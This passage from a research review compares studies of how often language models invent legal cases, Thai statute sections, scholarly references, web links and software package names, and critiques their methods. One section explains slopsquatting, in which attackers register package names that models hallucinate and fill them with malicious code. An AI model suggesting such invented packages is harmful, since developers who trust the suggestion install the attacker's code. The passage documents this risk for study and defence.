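The benchmark also has tasks in which the model checks a citation it is given. Scores on these range from about 41 to 96, and Chen and colleagues conclude that verification is easier than recall. That is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. In the task on citation errors, a model gets two points out of five for calling a correct citation wrong or for spotting a real error without correcting it. A model that called every citation wrong and never corrected one would therefore score 40 out of 100. Sixteen of the 21 models scored only slightly higher on that task, between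 41 and 48.

In the abstention experiment, telling the models not to guess led Llama-3.1-8B to abstain on 37.3% of the questions. The same instruction raised Qwen3-14B's abstention rate from 10.2% to 30.1%, but Mistral-7B's only from zero to 1.7%. Neither Qwen nor Mistral recalled more citations. Llama and Qwen still named authorities for more than 60% of the questions.

The choice of judge can also affect the scores substantially. In the main test, where GPT-4o-mini extracted and matched the citations, Qwen3-14B scored 2.54 on retrieval and 6.34 on completion. In the abstention experiment, where Qwen3-32B was the judge, Qwen3-14B scored about 0.1 on the same questions with the original prompt. The researchers counted malformed output from that judge as a wrong answer, which may account for some of the drop. They advise against comparing the absolute figures. A program that compared the citation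 strings would have avoided much of the problem.

### Thai statutes and the newest models

The newest model in the American studies is GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. For newer models, the best evidence comes from Thailand. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on legal questions drawn from 500 decisions of three Thai courts. The results date from November 2026 and include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4. The models cite statutes instead of cases, and the identifier is the name of a law and a section number.

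A registry for checking statute citations needs to include past versions of the law. A court decision stays in its reporter even if a later court overrules it, but a repealed section disappears from the current statute book. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai decisions and found that about half cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. A checker that used only current law would mistake many correct citations to repealed sections for fabrications. Their corpus contains dated versions of 106,041 sections from 5,912 laws.

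They count a citation as hallucinated if the law is not in the corpus, or if the law is there but has no such section. They can't use the corpus to check citations to amending acts, ministerial regulations, royal decrees that it doesn't contain, or sections of repealed laws whose text is missing. They exclude these, along with references that give no section number, from both the numerator and the denominator. This avoids penalising models for gaps in the corpus, but it also leaves invented ministerial regulations uncounted, so the rates may be somewhat too low.

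Each model answered once from memory and once with a tool that searches the law in force at the time of the decision:

| Model | Invented from memory, % | Invented with search tool, % | Searches per question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.02 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 0.1 | 0.0 | 45.5 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9 | 1.1 | 10.3 |
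| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 24.4 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 44.3 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 53.0 | 6.7 | 2.9 |

Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections that could be checked against the corpus, and all of them exist. It cited about twelve per court decision, so it didn't avoid errors by citing very little. Allowing for chance, its true rate of invented sections on similar questions is probably below 0.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one section out of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen invented four out of 4,489.

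The gap between models seems to come mainly from how much Thai law they know. When the researchers compared the sections that models cited from memory with those the courts relied on, the proprietary models from large providers had F1 scores of 0.26 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five of the open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) scored above 0.16. The proprietary GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal was an exception, scoring only 0.12 and inventing 11.1% of the sections it cited. It is a version of the open-weight GLM 5.3 Flash with extra legal training, which reduced fabrication only modestly.

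Statute numbering helps every model because sections mostly run in sequence. Thailand's Civil and Commercial Code has more than 1,500 sections, so a model that remembers the code's name and guesses a number in that range will usually cite a real section. Errors in the name of the law are easier to catch. Of the 19,815 citations that the researchers classed as hallucinated across all 33 models, 16,209 named a law that isn't in the statute book, and the other 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

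An existence check is therefore a weaker test of a model's legal knowledge here than it might seem. About three quarters of the sections that OpenThaiGPT cited from memory exist, but its F1 score against the sections the courts relied on was only 0.02. Even for Claude Fable 5.1 with the search tool, about 60% of citations on average were to sections that the court had not relied on. Some of those may still be relevant, for the same reason that an unmatched case in LegalCiteBench may be, but the zero in the table doesn't mean that the citations were correct.

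Fabrication nearly disappears when models use a search tool, because the tool returns real sections with identifiers they can copy. Nemotron 3 Nano's fabrication rate fell from 44.3% to 0.5%. OpenThaiGPT, Qwen3-8B and OpenThai 2.0 Legal had the tool but never called it, and they still invented about a fifth of their sections. OpenThai 2.0 Legal had been trained on Thai legal text, and the model it was built from did search, which suggests that the training taught it to answer without searching.

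These newest models may invent American cases more often than Thai sections. CourtListener searches some 18 million citations, while the Thai corpus has about 106,000 sections, so there is far more to remember. Guessing a case citation is also less likely to succeed, because an opinion starts on only some of a reporter's pages. The Thai results make it plausible that the best models now do much better than GPT-5.1 on American cases, but finding out would require repeating the American experiment.

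### How 1% and 58% can both be right

The biggest difference between the studies is whether the researchers or the model chose the cases. Dahl and colleagues picked federal cases at random, and most federal decisions are obscure. Liu and colleagues left the citations to the model, which can fill a brief with cases it has memorized. A model might have memorized one federal case in ten thoroughly and have no information about the others. If it always guessed about those, it would get close to 90% of questions about random cases wrong, but it could still write many briefs in which every citation was real.

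The studies also count different faults. If a brief cites ten real cases by their correct names, but one doesn't support the point it is cited for, Liu and colleagues would record no fabrications. The whole response would be a hallucination by the standard that Magesh, Surani and colleagues applied to research tools. LegalCiteBench's percentages are shares of failed responses only, so they can stay above 90% however many questions a model gets right.

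Rates differ between models even when the method is the same. In the ChatGPT experiment, they differed by a factor of about twenty between GPT-3.5 and the best GPT-4o release, and the Thai rates ranged from zero to 53%. A percentage without the model's name and date is therefore of little use in deciding whether to rely on a citation. For a brief that a chatbot drafted from memory, the per-citation rates from Liu and colleagues are the closest match, though they cover only ChatGPT and are a year old. For a question about a particular trial-court ruling, which is what Dahl and colleagues tested, whether the answer describes the case correctly is a bigger concern than whether the case exists.

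## How often do models invent scholarly references when asked for them?

In studies that asked language models for scholarly references from memory, the share invented ranged from under a tenth to nearly all. The best models tested in 2026 invented roughly one in ten to one in five. Wholly invented papers are uncommon when a model can search, but the references still often contain wrong details.

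### A ten-model audit

Later researchers usually start from a 2023 study by William Walters and Esther Wilder, who had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references by hand. According to Naser, they found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 had made up 18%.

Naser's own audit covers ten small and mid-sized models in four fields. The models produced 69,557 references, and a program looked for each one in Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. It scored the closest record out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. The main results count a reference as fabricated if it scores below 80, and a second set uses 65:

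| Model | Fabricated at threshold 80, % | Fabricated at threshold 65, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9 | 14.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3 | 16.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2 | 23.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3 | 18.1 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8 | 19.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8 | 22.8 |

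GPT-5-mini did much better than its predecessor, GPT-4o-mini, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did somewhat worse than Haiku 3.5. Both differences hold at either threshold. Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented names per mention in Churilov's test of package names, so a model that does poorly on papers does not necessarily do poorly on software packages.

The fabrication rate also varied by field. At the stricter threshold, the models fabricated 26.6% of references in AI and language processing, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. Naser attributes this to AI researchers posting their papers and discussing them freely online, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, which probably contribute less to training data. In line with this, 77% to 92% of each model's confirmed references were open access, compared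 with about half of the literature as a whole.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found even larger differences within computer science. They asked 13 models for references in 40 subfields and checked about 332,000 titles. The average share of invented references ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. The share also rose with the date on the reference, from 27.6% for 2000 to 98.8% for 2025, which most of the models' training data could hardly have covered.

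The rates for individual models in that test ran from 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. GPT-5 invented 50.9%, which is surprisingly high given that Naser reports 11.4% for the smaller GPT-5-mini. Part of the reason may be that Xu and colleagues asked for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, while some of Naser's prompts supplied real papers to choose from. But DeepSeek V3.1 did better in the test by Xu and colleagues than in Naser's, so harder prompts can't fully explain the differences, and the fabrication rate depends on both the model and the test.

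None of 3,030 responses to Naser's control prompt contained a formal citation, but the prompt told the models not to cite anything. The result shows only that they followed that instruction, so it doesn't establish Naser's further conclusion that models invent references only because people ask for them.

### Invented or garbled?

The two columns of the table differ so much because many references score between 65 and 79. By Naser's counts, about 16,900 references fall in that band, or 58% of those classed as fabricated under the stricter threshold. Naser's web check found that 71 of 75 references in the band were real, as were 8 of 75 that scored below 65.

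If those proportions hold throughout, about 11,700 of the 69,557 references describe papers that don't exist, which is 17% rather than the headline 41.7%. This estimate is rough because the samples are small, the checking model may have counted too many near misses as matches, and the easy prompts that supplied real papers lower the figure. Still, it seems likely that more than half of the "hallucinated" references in this audit are inaccurate descriptions of real papers.

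Someone who only wants to find the paper can often correct the errors in a reference, but if they paste it into a manuscript as it is, those errors end up in print.

### Right paper, wrong details

Topaz and colleagues measured errors in references to real papers in their closed-book test of 26 models on biomedical passages. In 7,581 responses, the title matched a real paper and the DOI or PubMed number led to it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. Typically the model named the first author correctly and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper in about 77% of responses, but Opus got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet in 28.7%.

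In another 12.0% of all responses, the title was real but no identifier led to the paper. One model gave the exact title of a study on cardiovascular fat tissue with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. A check of only the number or only the title would find a record.

The most detailed breakdown by bibliographic field comes from a test of models that could search the web. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for each paper's entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. The year was right in 88.3% of cases, the title in 80.6%, the DOI in 75.5% and the issue number in 72.0%. The first author's surname was right about 91%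 of the time, but the full set of surnames only 80%.

The gap between titles and DOIs is wider than those figures suggest, because most of the faulty titles differed only slightly from the true one, while 16% of the DOIs were missing. But the prompt supplied the title, so this experiment can't show that models recall titles better than DOIs.

There are good reasons to expect models to get DOIs wrong more often than titles. People write out a paper's title wherever they discuss it, while its DOI appears mainly in reference lists and on publishers' pages. The words of a title also fit together and fit the topic, so a model that has learned part of a title has a fair chance of completing it, but it can't work out a random DOI suffix this way. Small mistakes also matter more in a DOI. Readers can still find a paper if its title is missing a word, but a DOI with one wrong digit leads nowhere or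 to another paper.

Outright invention was rare in these entries. Only 1.8% of fields had no traceable source, and 10.1% were missing. Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 895 had one or two faulty fields, and only 14 had three or more fields from a different paper. Certain errors tended to occur together; for example, when the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore suggest checking author, venue and year first, because a wrong paper will usually show up in those fields.

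They also tried to repair the entries with clibib, a program that fetches the publisher's record from bibliographic databases. When GPT-5 and Claude could call the program while writing, the share of correct fields rose from 80.9% to 85.3%. When a separate step fetched the record afterwards and had the model revise its entry, the share of correct fields across all three models rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, and the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

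Both gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers had used clibib to compile much of the answer key. The separate step also looked papers up by the address or DOI in the benchmark's own files, which a user with only a model's draft would not have. Copying a record is surely better than recalling it, but the first, smaller gain better indicates what users would see.

### Famous papers and obscure ones

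In Niimi's test of 100 references, GPT-4.1 described papers more accurately the more they had been cited. A curve fitted to the results rises fastest at about 90 citations. Among the partly wrong references, the accuracy of titles and first authors improved steadily from low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that blogs and lecture notes mention a title and first author, but page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists.

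The year showed almost no relationship with citation count (a correlation of 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model generates a plausible date from the topic instead of recalling it. However, the wrong years may result from the prompt, in which Niimi asked for "recent" papers. In all four faulty references that Niimi prints as examples, the model gave the year 2023 for a paper from 2020, 2021 or 2022. Topaz and colleagues, who didn't ask for recent work, found that the year was nearly always right when the paper was right.

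Models can blend details from several papers even when the real paper is famous. One reference combined the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" with the author list from the original paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images. The real paper had 19,612 citations, but its authors had published two versions with similar titles, other people had written surveys, and the model seems to have merged them. Accuracy also varies by topic. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same references, reports the best results on established image-processing topics and poor ones on newer techniques for language models.

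Even with search, models cite popular papers more accurately than others. In the BibTeX experiment, they got 92.7% of fields right for popular papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Page-number accuracy fell from 93.2% on popular papers to 41.4% on recent ones. The models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers, so failure to search doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

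Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely on memory even when they can search. That is plausible, but popular papers are also easier to find online. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the companies don't reveal whether a model copied or recalled a field. Search quality clearly matters, since Gemini's accuracy was 9.7 points lower on recent papers than on popular ones, while Claude's was 38.7 points lower.

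### Newer models without search

In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors and abstract of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. They ran every prompt at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. At low effort, 78.3% of the references matched a database record closely, 9.4% matched loosely and 12.4% did not match. At high effort, the figures were 84.8%, 8.5% and 6.8%.

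At high effort, GPT-5.5 invented 6.8% of its references if all the loose matches are real papers, and 15.2% if none are. Both figures count every unmatched reference as invented, but some may be real works that the databases lack.

It isn't clear why more effort helps. The model's summaries of its own reasoning mentioned uncertainty and checking far more often at high effort. But among answers at the same effort setting, those whose summaries mentioned more checking were not consistently more accurate. The model had no search tool, so it could check a reference only against its own memory.

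Topaz and colleagues found higher rates. In their test, the five models released in 2026 fabricated references in 35.3% of responses. GPT-5.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses. Their task was harder because each passage needed one particular kind of source, while Mobini and colleagues let the model fill twenty places with papers it could recall. The studies of court cases differ in the same way.

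The newest model in either test dates from May 2026, and neither test covers Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models. Fable 5.2's near-zero fabrication rate on Thai statutes may not carry over to papers, which are far more numerous.

### When models agree

A reference is much more likely to be real if several models produce it. In Naser's audit, 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave matched a real paper. The share rose to 87.4% for titles given by two models and 95.6% for those given by three or more. Repeated answers from a single model show a similar pattern. Different models can all reproduce the title of a well-known paper, but they seldom invent the same title because there are so many plausible ones.

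Topaz and colleagues offer some support for the second half of that explanation. When models invented a reference for a passage that had been published with a fake one, the new title bore little resemblance to the published fake title.

Agreement is weaker evidence when the models are related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared far more titles than most pairs, presumably because OpenAI trained them on similar data. Naser's percentages would also be too favourable if they include the prompts that supplied a list of real papers, since models choosing from the same list will often choose the same papers.

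As models improve, a filter that keeps only repeated references discards a larger share of real ones. In the GPT-5.5 experiment, 7,334 references from the low-effort lists appeared again at high effort, and about 89% of those were verified, based on the counts that Mobini and colleagues give. Of the references that did not reappear, about 72% were verified. Discarding them would have removed some 9,100 verified papers, probably the less famous ones that a researcher would be least likely to know already.

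### What search changes

A model with web search usually cites web addresses, which have no complete registry. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, instead used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. Their program requested each address and, if the site returned an error or didn't respond, searched the archive for a saved copy. A saved copy meant the page had once existed and the link had gone dead. If there was no copy, they counted the address as invented. They made an exception for sites that refused access, because many block automated visitors.

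They applied this to ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Six of the ten show the range:

| System | Links | Not working, % | Invented, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 3.5 |
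| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 13.3 |

Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but their method can overcount invented addresses as well as undercount them. A real page counts as invented if it is no longer online and the archive never saved it. An invented address can be counted as real if the site responds with a general page instead of an error.

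They report that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than ordinary search models do, 10.7% against 4.8%. That comparison depends on one product, Gemini's agent, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than most of the search models did. How a system handles its search results probably matters more than whether it is a deep research agent. Four GPT models with search gave about 110 non-working links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them, which suggests that the models made up those addresses instead of copying them from search results.

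To correct the links, the researchers released a program called urlhealth, which runs the same two checks. Three models could call it while answering 435 questions and replace any link that failed. The share of links confirmed as broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the program could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, and when the researchers looked more closely at 600 such links, they found 11% dead. The final figures may therefore miss about one or two broken links in every hundred links. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the check but kept proposing addresses that had already failed.

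Three studies examined scholarly references from systems with search, and two found hardly any invented ones. *BizSage* (2026) had the research agent it introduces and several others write twenty literature surveys each, then looked up every citation in Crossref and reviewed the unmatched ones by hand. None of BizSage's 894 citations was invented. Among the other agents, EvoScientist invented two citations and InternAgent-1.5 invented five.

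*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's NotebookLM on 102 articles and found no invented references in five scored searches. But a NotebookLM search that the researchers had excluded from scoring returned a nonexistent article with the DOI of an unrelated paper.

Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that turning on search and step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect across the 13 models they tested. Those models date from late 2024 to September 2025 and had to return long lists in a fixed format. A model can have a search tool and not use it, as happened with some in the Thai statute test, or search once and fill the rest of a thirty-item list from memory. Agents built for literature surveys probably take more of their references directly from search results.

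Models that cite real papers can still pick irrelevant ones or misquote them. About 40% of the real papers that InternAgent-1.5 cited came from unrelated fields. NotebookLM cited articles that exist but altered seven of its quotations. All of these references would pass a Crossref lookup.

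## How often do models invent software packages?

In 2024, about one in twenty of the package names that OpenAI's models suggested did not exist, compared with more than one in five for open-weight models. Large models released in late 2025 and early 2026 invent 3.6% to 5.0% of the names they suggest, while small models that people can run on their own computers invent from a sixth to nearly half. The rates for large models are lower than most rates for scholarly references. But an invented package name carries a risk that an invented paper doesn't, because a stranger can publish a real package under that name.

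### From a line of code to an install request

A Python program usually starts with import statements, which load code from packages. If a package isn't installed, the program stops with an error, and the developer installs it with a command such as `pip install requests`. When a model writes the program, its answer sometimes already includes this command.

If nobody has registered the name in that command, PyPI returns an error and the developer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and register one of them with malicious code. Developers who later get the same suggestion and trust it will install that code, which can run during installation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in April 2025, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted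 Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026). It combines "slop", meaning careless AI output, with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering likely misspellings of popular packages.

An attacker who registers a package name invented by a model needs no access to the model or the victim's computer, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov points out. Checking that the package exists can't stop the attack, because the attacker has already registered it.

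Churilov therefore prints only invented names that an outsider could not register. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write code that sets up a monitoring library. The code loads the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/auto` and then the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. The `@opentelemetry` scope already holds 170 packages, and only its owner can add another. The false name looks like a shortened version of the real one, and a developer reading the code would have little reason to doubt it.

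### The 2024 baseline

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues ran the first large test. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code. About half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. A language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

Code alone doesn't reliably show which packages it needs, and install commands appeared in only about 7% of the output, so the researchers mostly got package names by asking the models. They gave each model its own code and asked which packages the code required, then gave it the original task and asked which packages the task required. They compared every name with complete lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

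The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of these mentions matched no registered package. The unmatched mentions included 205,474 distinct names. The share of mentions that were unmatched was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%, and the best open model, a small version of DeepSeek Coder, had 13.63%. The open models were probably much smaller than OpenAI's, so the gap may have more to do with size than with whether a model is open.

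An invented package name is more useful to an attacker if the model keeps producing it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. This means some invented names are the model's most likely answer to a prompt, while others are accidents of random sampling.

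This helps to explain the results when the researchers varied the temperature. Lowering it makes unlikely names rarer, but it can't remove an invented name that is already the model's most likely answer. For OpenAI's models, the rate of invented names rose only slightly between temperatures 0 and 1, then climbed steeply. At 2, the highest setting, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its package names and GPT-4 invented 8.9%. At their own highest settings, the open models invented more names than they got right. Other ways of restricting the models to their most likely tokens raised the rate slightly on average.

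Most of the invented names were not misspellings. The researchers measured how many single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions separate each invented Python name from the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were within two edits, and 48.6% were six or more away. Real JavaScript packages accounted for 8.7% of the invented Python names, so in those cases the model gave a real package name for the wrong language. Packages that PyPI had since deleted accounted for 0.17%.

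### The same prompts on newer models

Churilov gave these prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. Each model invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages it mentioned, according to the November 2026 version of the study, which replaces the higher figures in earlier versions. The models rank differently when the rate is calculated per response instead of per package.

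The best of the new models did no better than GPT-4 Turbo did in 2024, but the two studies collected names differently, so the leading models may still have improved. Churilov took names from import statements and install commands, without asking the models for lists. Spracklen and colleagues obtained almost four names per piece of code, and Churilov only about one per answered prompt. A model asked for a list probably includes packages it knows less well, which would have raised the 2024 rates.

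Import statements can also push the rate up, because Churilov could correct for mismatches between module and package names only with a table of about 1,157 common modules, so rarer mismatches still count as inventions. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which could lower their rates. With errors possible in both directions, the safest reading is that the best models of both periods are in roughly the same range. The improvement among open models is easier to believe because it is so large. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.80%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

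The source of the prompt mattered more than the choice among these five models:

| Prompts | Older topics, % of mentions invented | Topics popular in 2023, % of mentions invented |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 2.28 | 3.10 |
| Tasks written by a language model | 4.79 | 5.44 |

Churilov suggests that synthetic prompts differ more from the models' training data. Another, simpler reason may be that each synthetic task started as the description of a particular package, so it tends to call for a specialised one, while many Stack Overflow questions need no package at all. The rates are higher for 2023 topics probably because people had written less about those packages. Training that ended too early is an unlikely cause, since these models are much newer than those topics.

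None of this covers Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models, and Churilov didn't test coding agents. An agent that tries to install an invented package gets an error and can correct itself, unless an attacker has registered the name.

### Is Python really worse than JavaScript?

All five models Churilov tested invented a larger share of their Python package names than of their JavaScript ones. Spracklen and colleagues had found the opposite. The change might come from the models or from how researchers collect the names.

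Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues had already found a higher median rate for Python than for JavaScript in *Importing Phantoms* (2025). They point out that npm is much larger than PyPI (about 4.2 million packages to 857,000, by Churilov's figures), so a made-up JavaScript name is more likely to match a real package and not be counted as invented. The size difference is a good reason to expect lower JavaScript rates in general, but it can't explain the reversal, because npm was already several times larger when Spracklen and colleagues did their test.

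Churilov's explanation is that Python package names follow less consistent conventions, which gives a model more ways to build a plausible wrong name. But Python's conventions were no more consistent in 2024.

A third study helps here. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, tested eight small open models and, like Spracklen and colleagues, asked them for lists of packages:

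| Study | Source of the names | Python, % invented | JavaScript, % invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Mostly lists from the model | 15.8 | 21.3 |
| Djire and colleagues | Lists from the model | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Churilov | Imports and install commands in code | 4.4 to 6.0 | 1.7 to 2.9 |

When models are asked to list packages, the rate of invented names is higher for JavaScript than for Python overall, though this was true of only four of the eight models that Djire and colleagues tested. When studies count the names in import statements instead, as Krishna and colleagues also did, the rate is higher for Python. Mismatches between module and package names are mainly a Python problem, so counting imports probably inflates the Python rate more than the JavaScript rate. It is unclear whether this explains the whole reversal, but asking Churilov's five models for package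 lists would settle much of the question.

Djire and colleagues also show that the measured rate depends on how standard-library modules are counted. Python comes with modules such as `os` and `json`, which nobody needs to install and which a PyPI lookup may therefore miss. Counting these modules as inventions raised the Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%, which made Python look worse than JavaScript. Churilov checked for this error and found no standard-library names among the supposed inventions.

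Invented packages are even harder to count for Rust, a language for fast, low-level software whose packages are called crates. Krishna and colleagues found a mean invention rate of 24.7% for Rust, higher than for Python or JavaScript. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Opus and three open models on 2,794 tasks. They classed 22% of all crate references as invented, with rates ranging from 16% for Gemini to 27% for Claude.

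Those figures are probably too high. The researchers report that 45% of the supposed crates were parts of Rust's standard library. They regard these as errors by the models, but a Rust program that has imported a standard module can correctly refer to it by its short name. A checker that treats whatever precedes a double colon as a crate would flag this correct code. In addition, five of the ten most frequent "crates" are names of standard types with a stray letter t in front, which suggests that the program extracting them misread tab characters.

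The rate also hardly varied with model size. Qwen2.5-Coder's rate was 20.4% with half a billion parameters and 20.1% with 32 billion. If the test mainly measured knowledge of Rust crates, the larger model should have done much better.

Even when a model does invent a Rust crate, naming it in the code doesn't download it, as Zheng and colleagues explain. The developer must also list it in a separate project file before it can be installed.

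### Names that all the models invent

Churilov found 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript, that all five models invented. They make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 invented mentions, or 42%. Most of the other names appeared only once or twice. This is compatible with Spracklen and colleagues' earlier finding that 81% of invented names each came from only one model, because models can share a few invented names even if most names are rare.

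Agreement between models is good evidence that a scholarly reference is real, but weaker evidence that a software package is, as the 104 package names show. A package name is one or two words that usually describe what the package does, so different models can easily invent the same name.

Chance convergence is only part of the explanation, though. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, and that every model developer's training data includes the same posts. The models would then be repeating a name that people use for a package the registry lists under a different name. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, such a name is grounded in the training data even though it is the wrong name to use when installing the package.

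Churilov also suggests that models extend a naming convention too far. Four of the shared JavaScript names belong to Ember, a framework for building websites. Ember programs import modules such as `@ember/service`, whose names look exactly like npm package names, but Ember ships these modules inside its main package. Telling someone to install `@ember/service` is a mistake, but importing it is correct Ember code. Churilov excluded correct import names only for Python, so some of the 148 mentions of these four names may not be errors.

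Fifty-four of the 104 shared names are a single edit away from a registered package, such as a plural in place of a singular, and they account for 1,571 of the shared mentions. Some of these near matches are coincidental, because a six-character name has nearly 500 possible one-edit neighbours and so many packages are registered. Churilov doesn't estimate how many. However, 81 of the 104 shared names (78%) are within two edits of a real package, compared with 13.4% of the invented Python names in 2024. This wide gap suggests that many shared names are real package names that the models reproduced with small errors.

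The two models that shared the most invented names, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, come from different companies. They had 34% of their combined invented names in common, and Churilov can't tell whether they learned from similar data or merely build names in similar ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one of the smallest overlaps of any pair, at about 18%, although models from the same company might be expected to share the most names if common training data causes the overlap.

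### Small models

Developers who want to keep their code private or avoid fees can run a small open model on their own computer. Djire and colleagues tested models with one to eight billion parameters in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Across the four languages, the share of package names that were invented ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. They tested three model families in two sizes, and in each family the larger version's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower.

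Showing models real package names before they answered helped less consistently than the search tool did for Thai statutes. Djire and colleagues retrieved five relevant packages for each task and added them to the prompt. On average, this cut the rate of invented packages by 10.7 percentage points in Python and by more than 20 in Ruby and Rust, but raised it by 12.7 points in JavaScript. They suspect a problem with their index of npm packages caused the increase. Models can also still add names that weren't among the five.

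In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 300 handwritten Python prompts, a third of them meant to provoke errors. The larger Llama 3.3 70B took over when the small model kept failing. Their detector flagged 179 of 823 package names (22%), but only 89 of those (11% of all names) were missing from PyPI. The other 90 exist there, but a classifier marked them as suspicious, based mainly on how many maintainers a package lists and whether it links to GitHub. Raj and Sahu treat these 90 as low-quality imitations of well-known projects, though they did not examine each one. At least some may come from ordinary code, such as `skimage`, the correct import name for the package scikit-image.

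### When the prompt contains a false name

Ten of Raj and Sahu's prompts asked by name for packages that don't exist. Llama 3.1 8B used the false name once, a similar name three times, and real packages the other six times. One of the similar names was the everyday name of a real library. This is better than one might expect from a small model, but ten prompts are far too few to estimate a rate.

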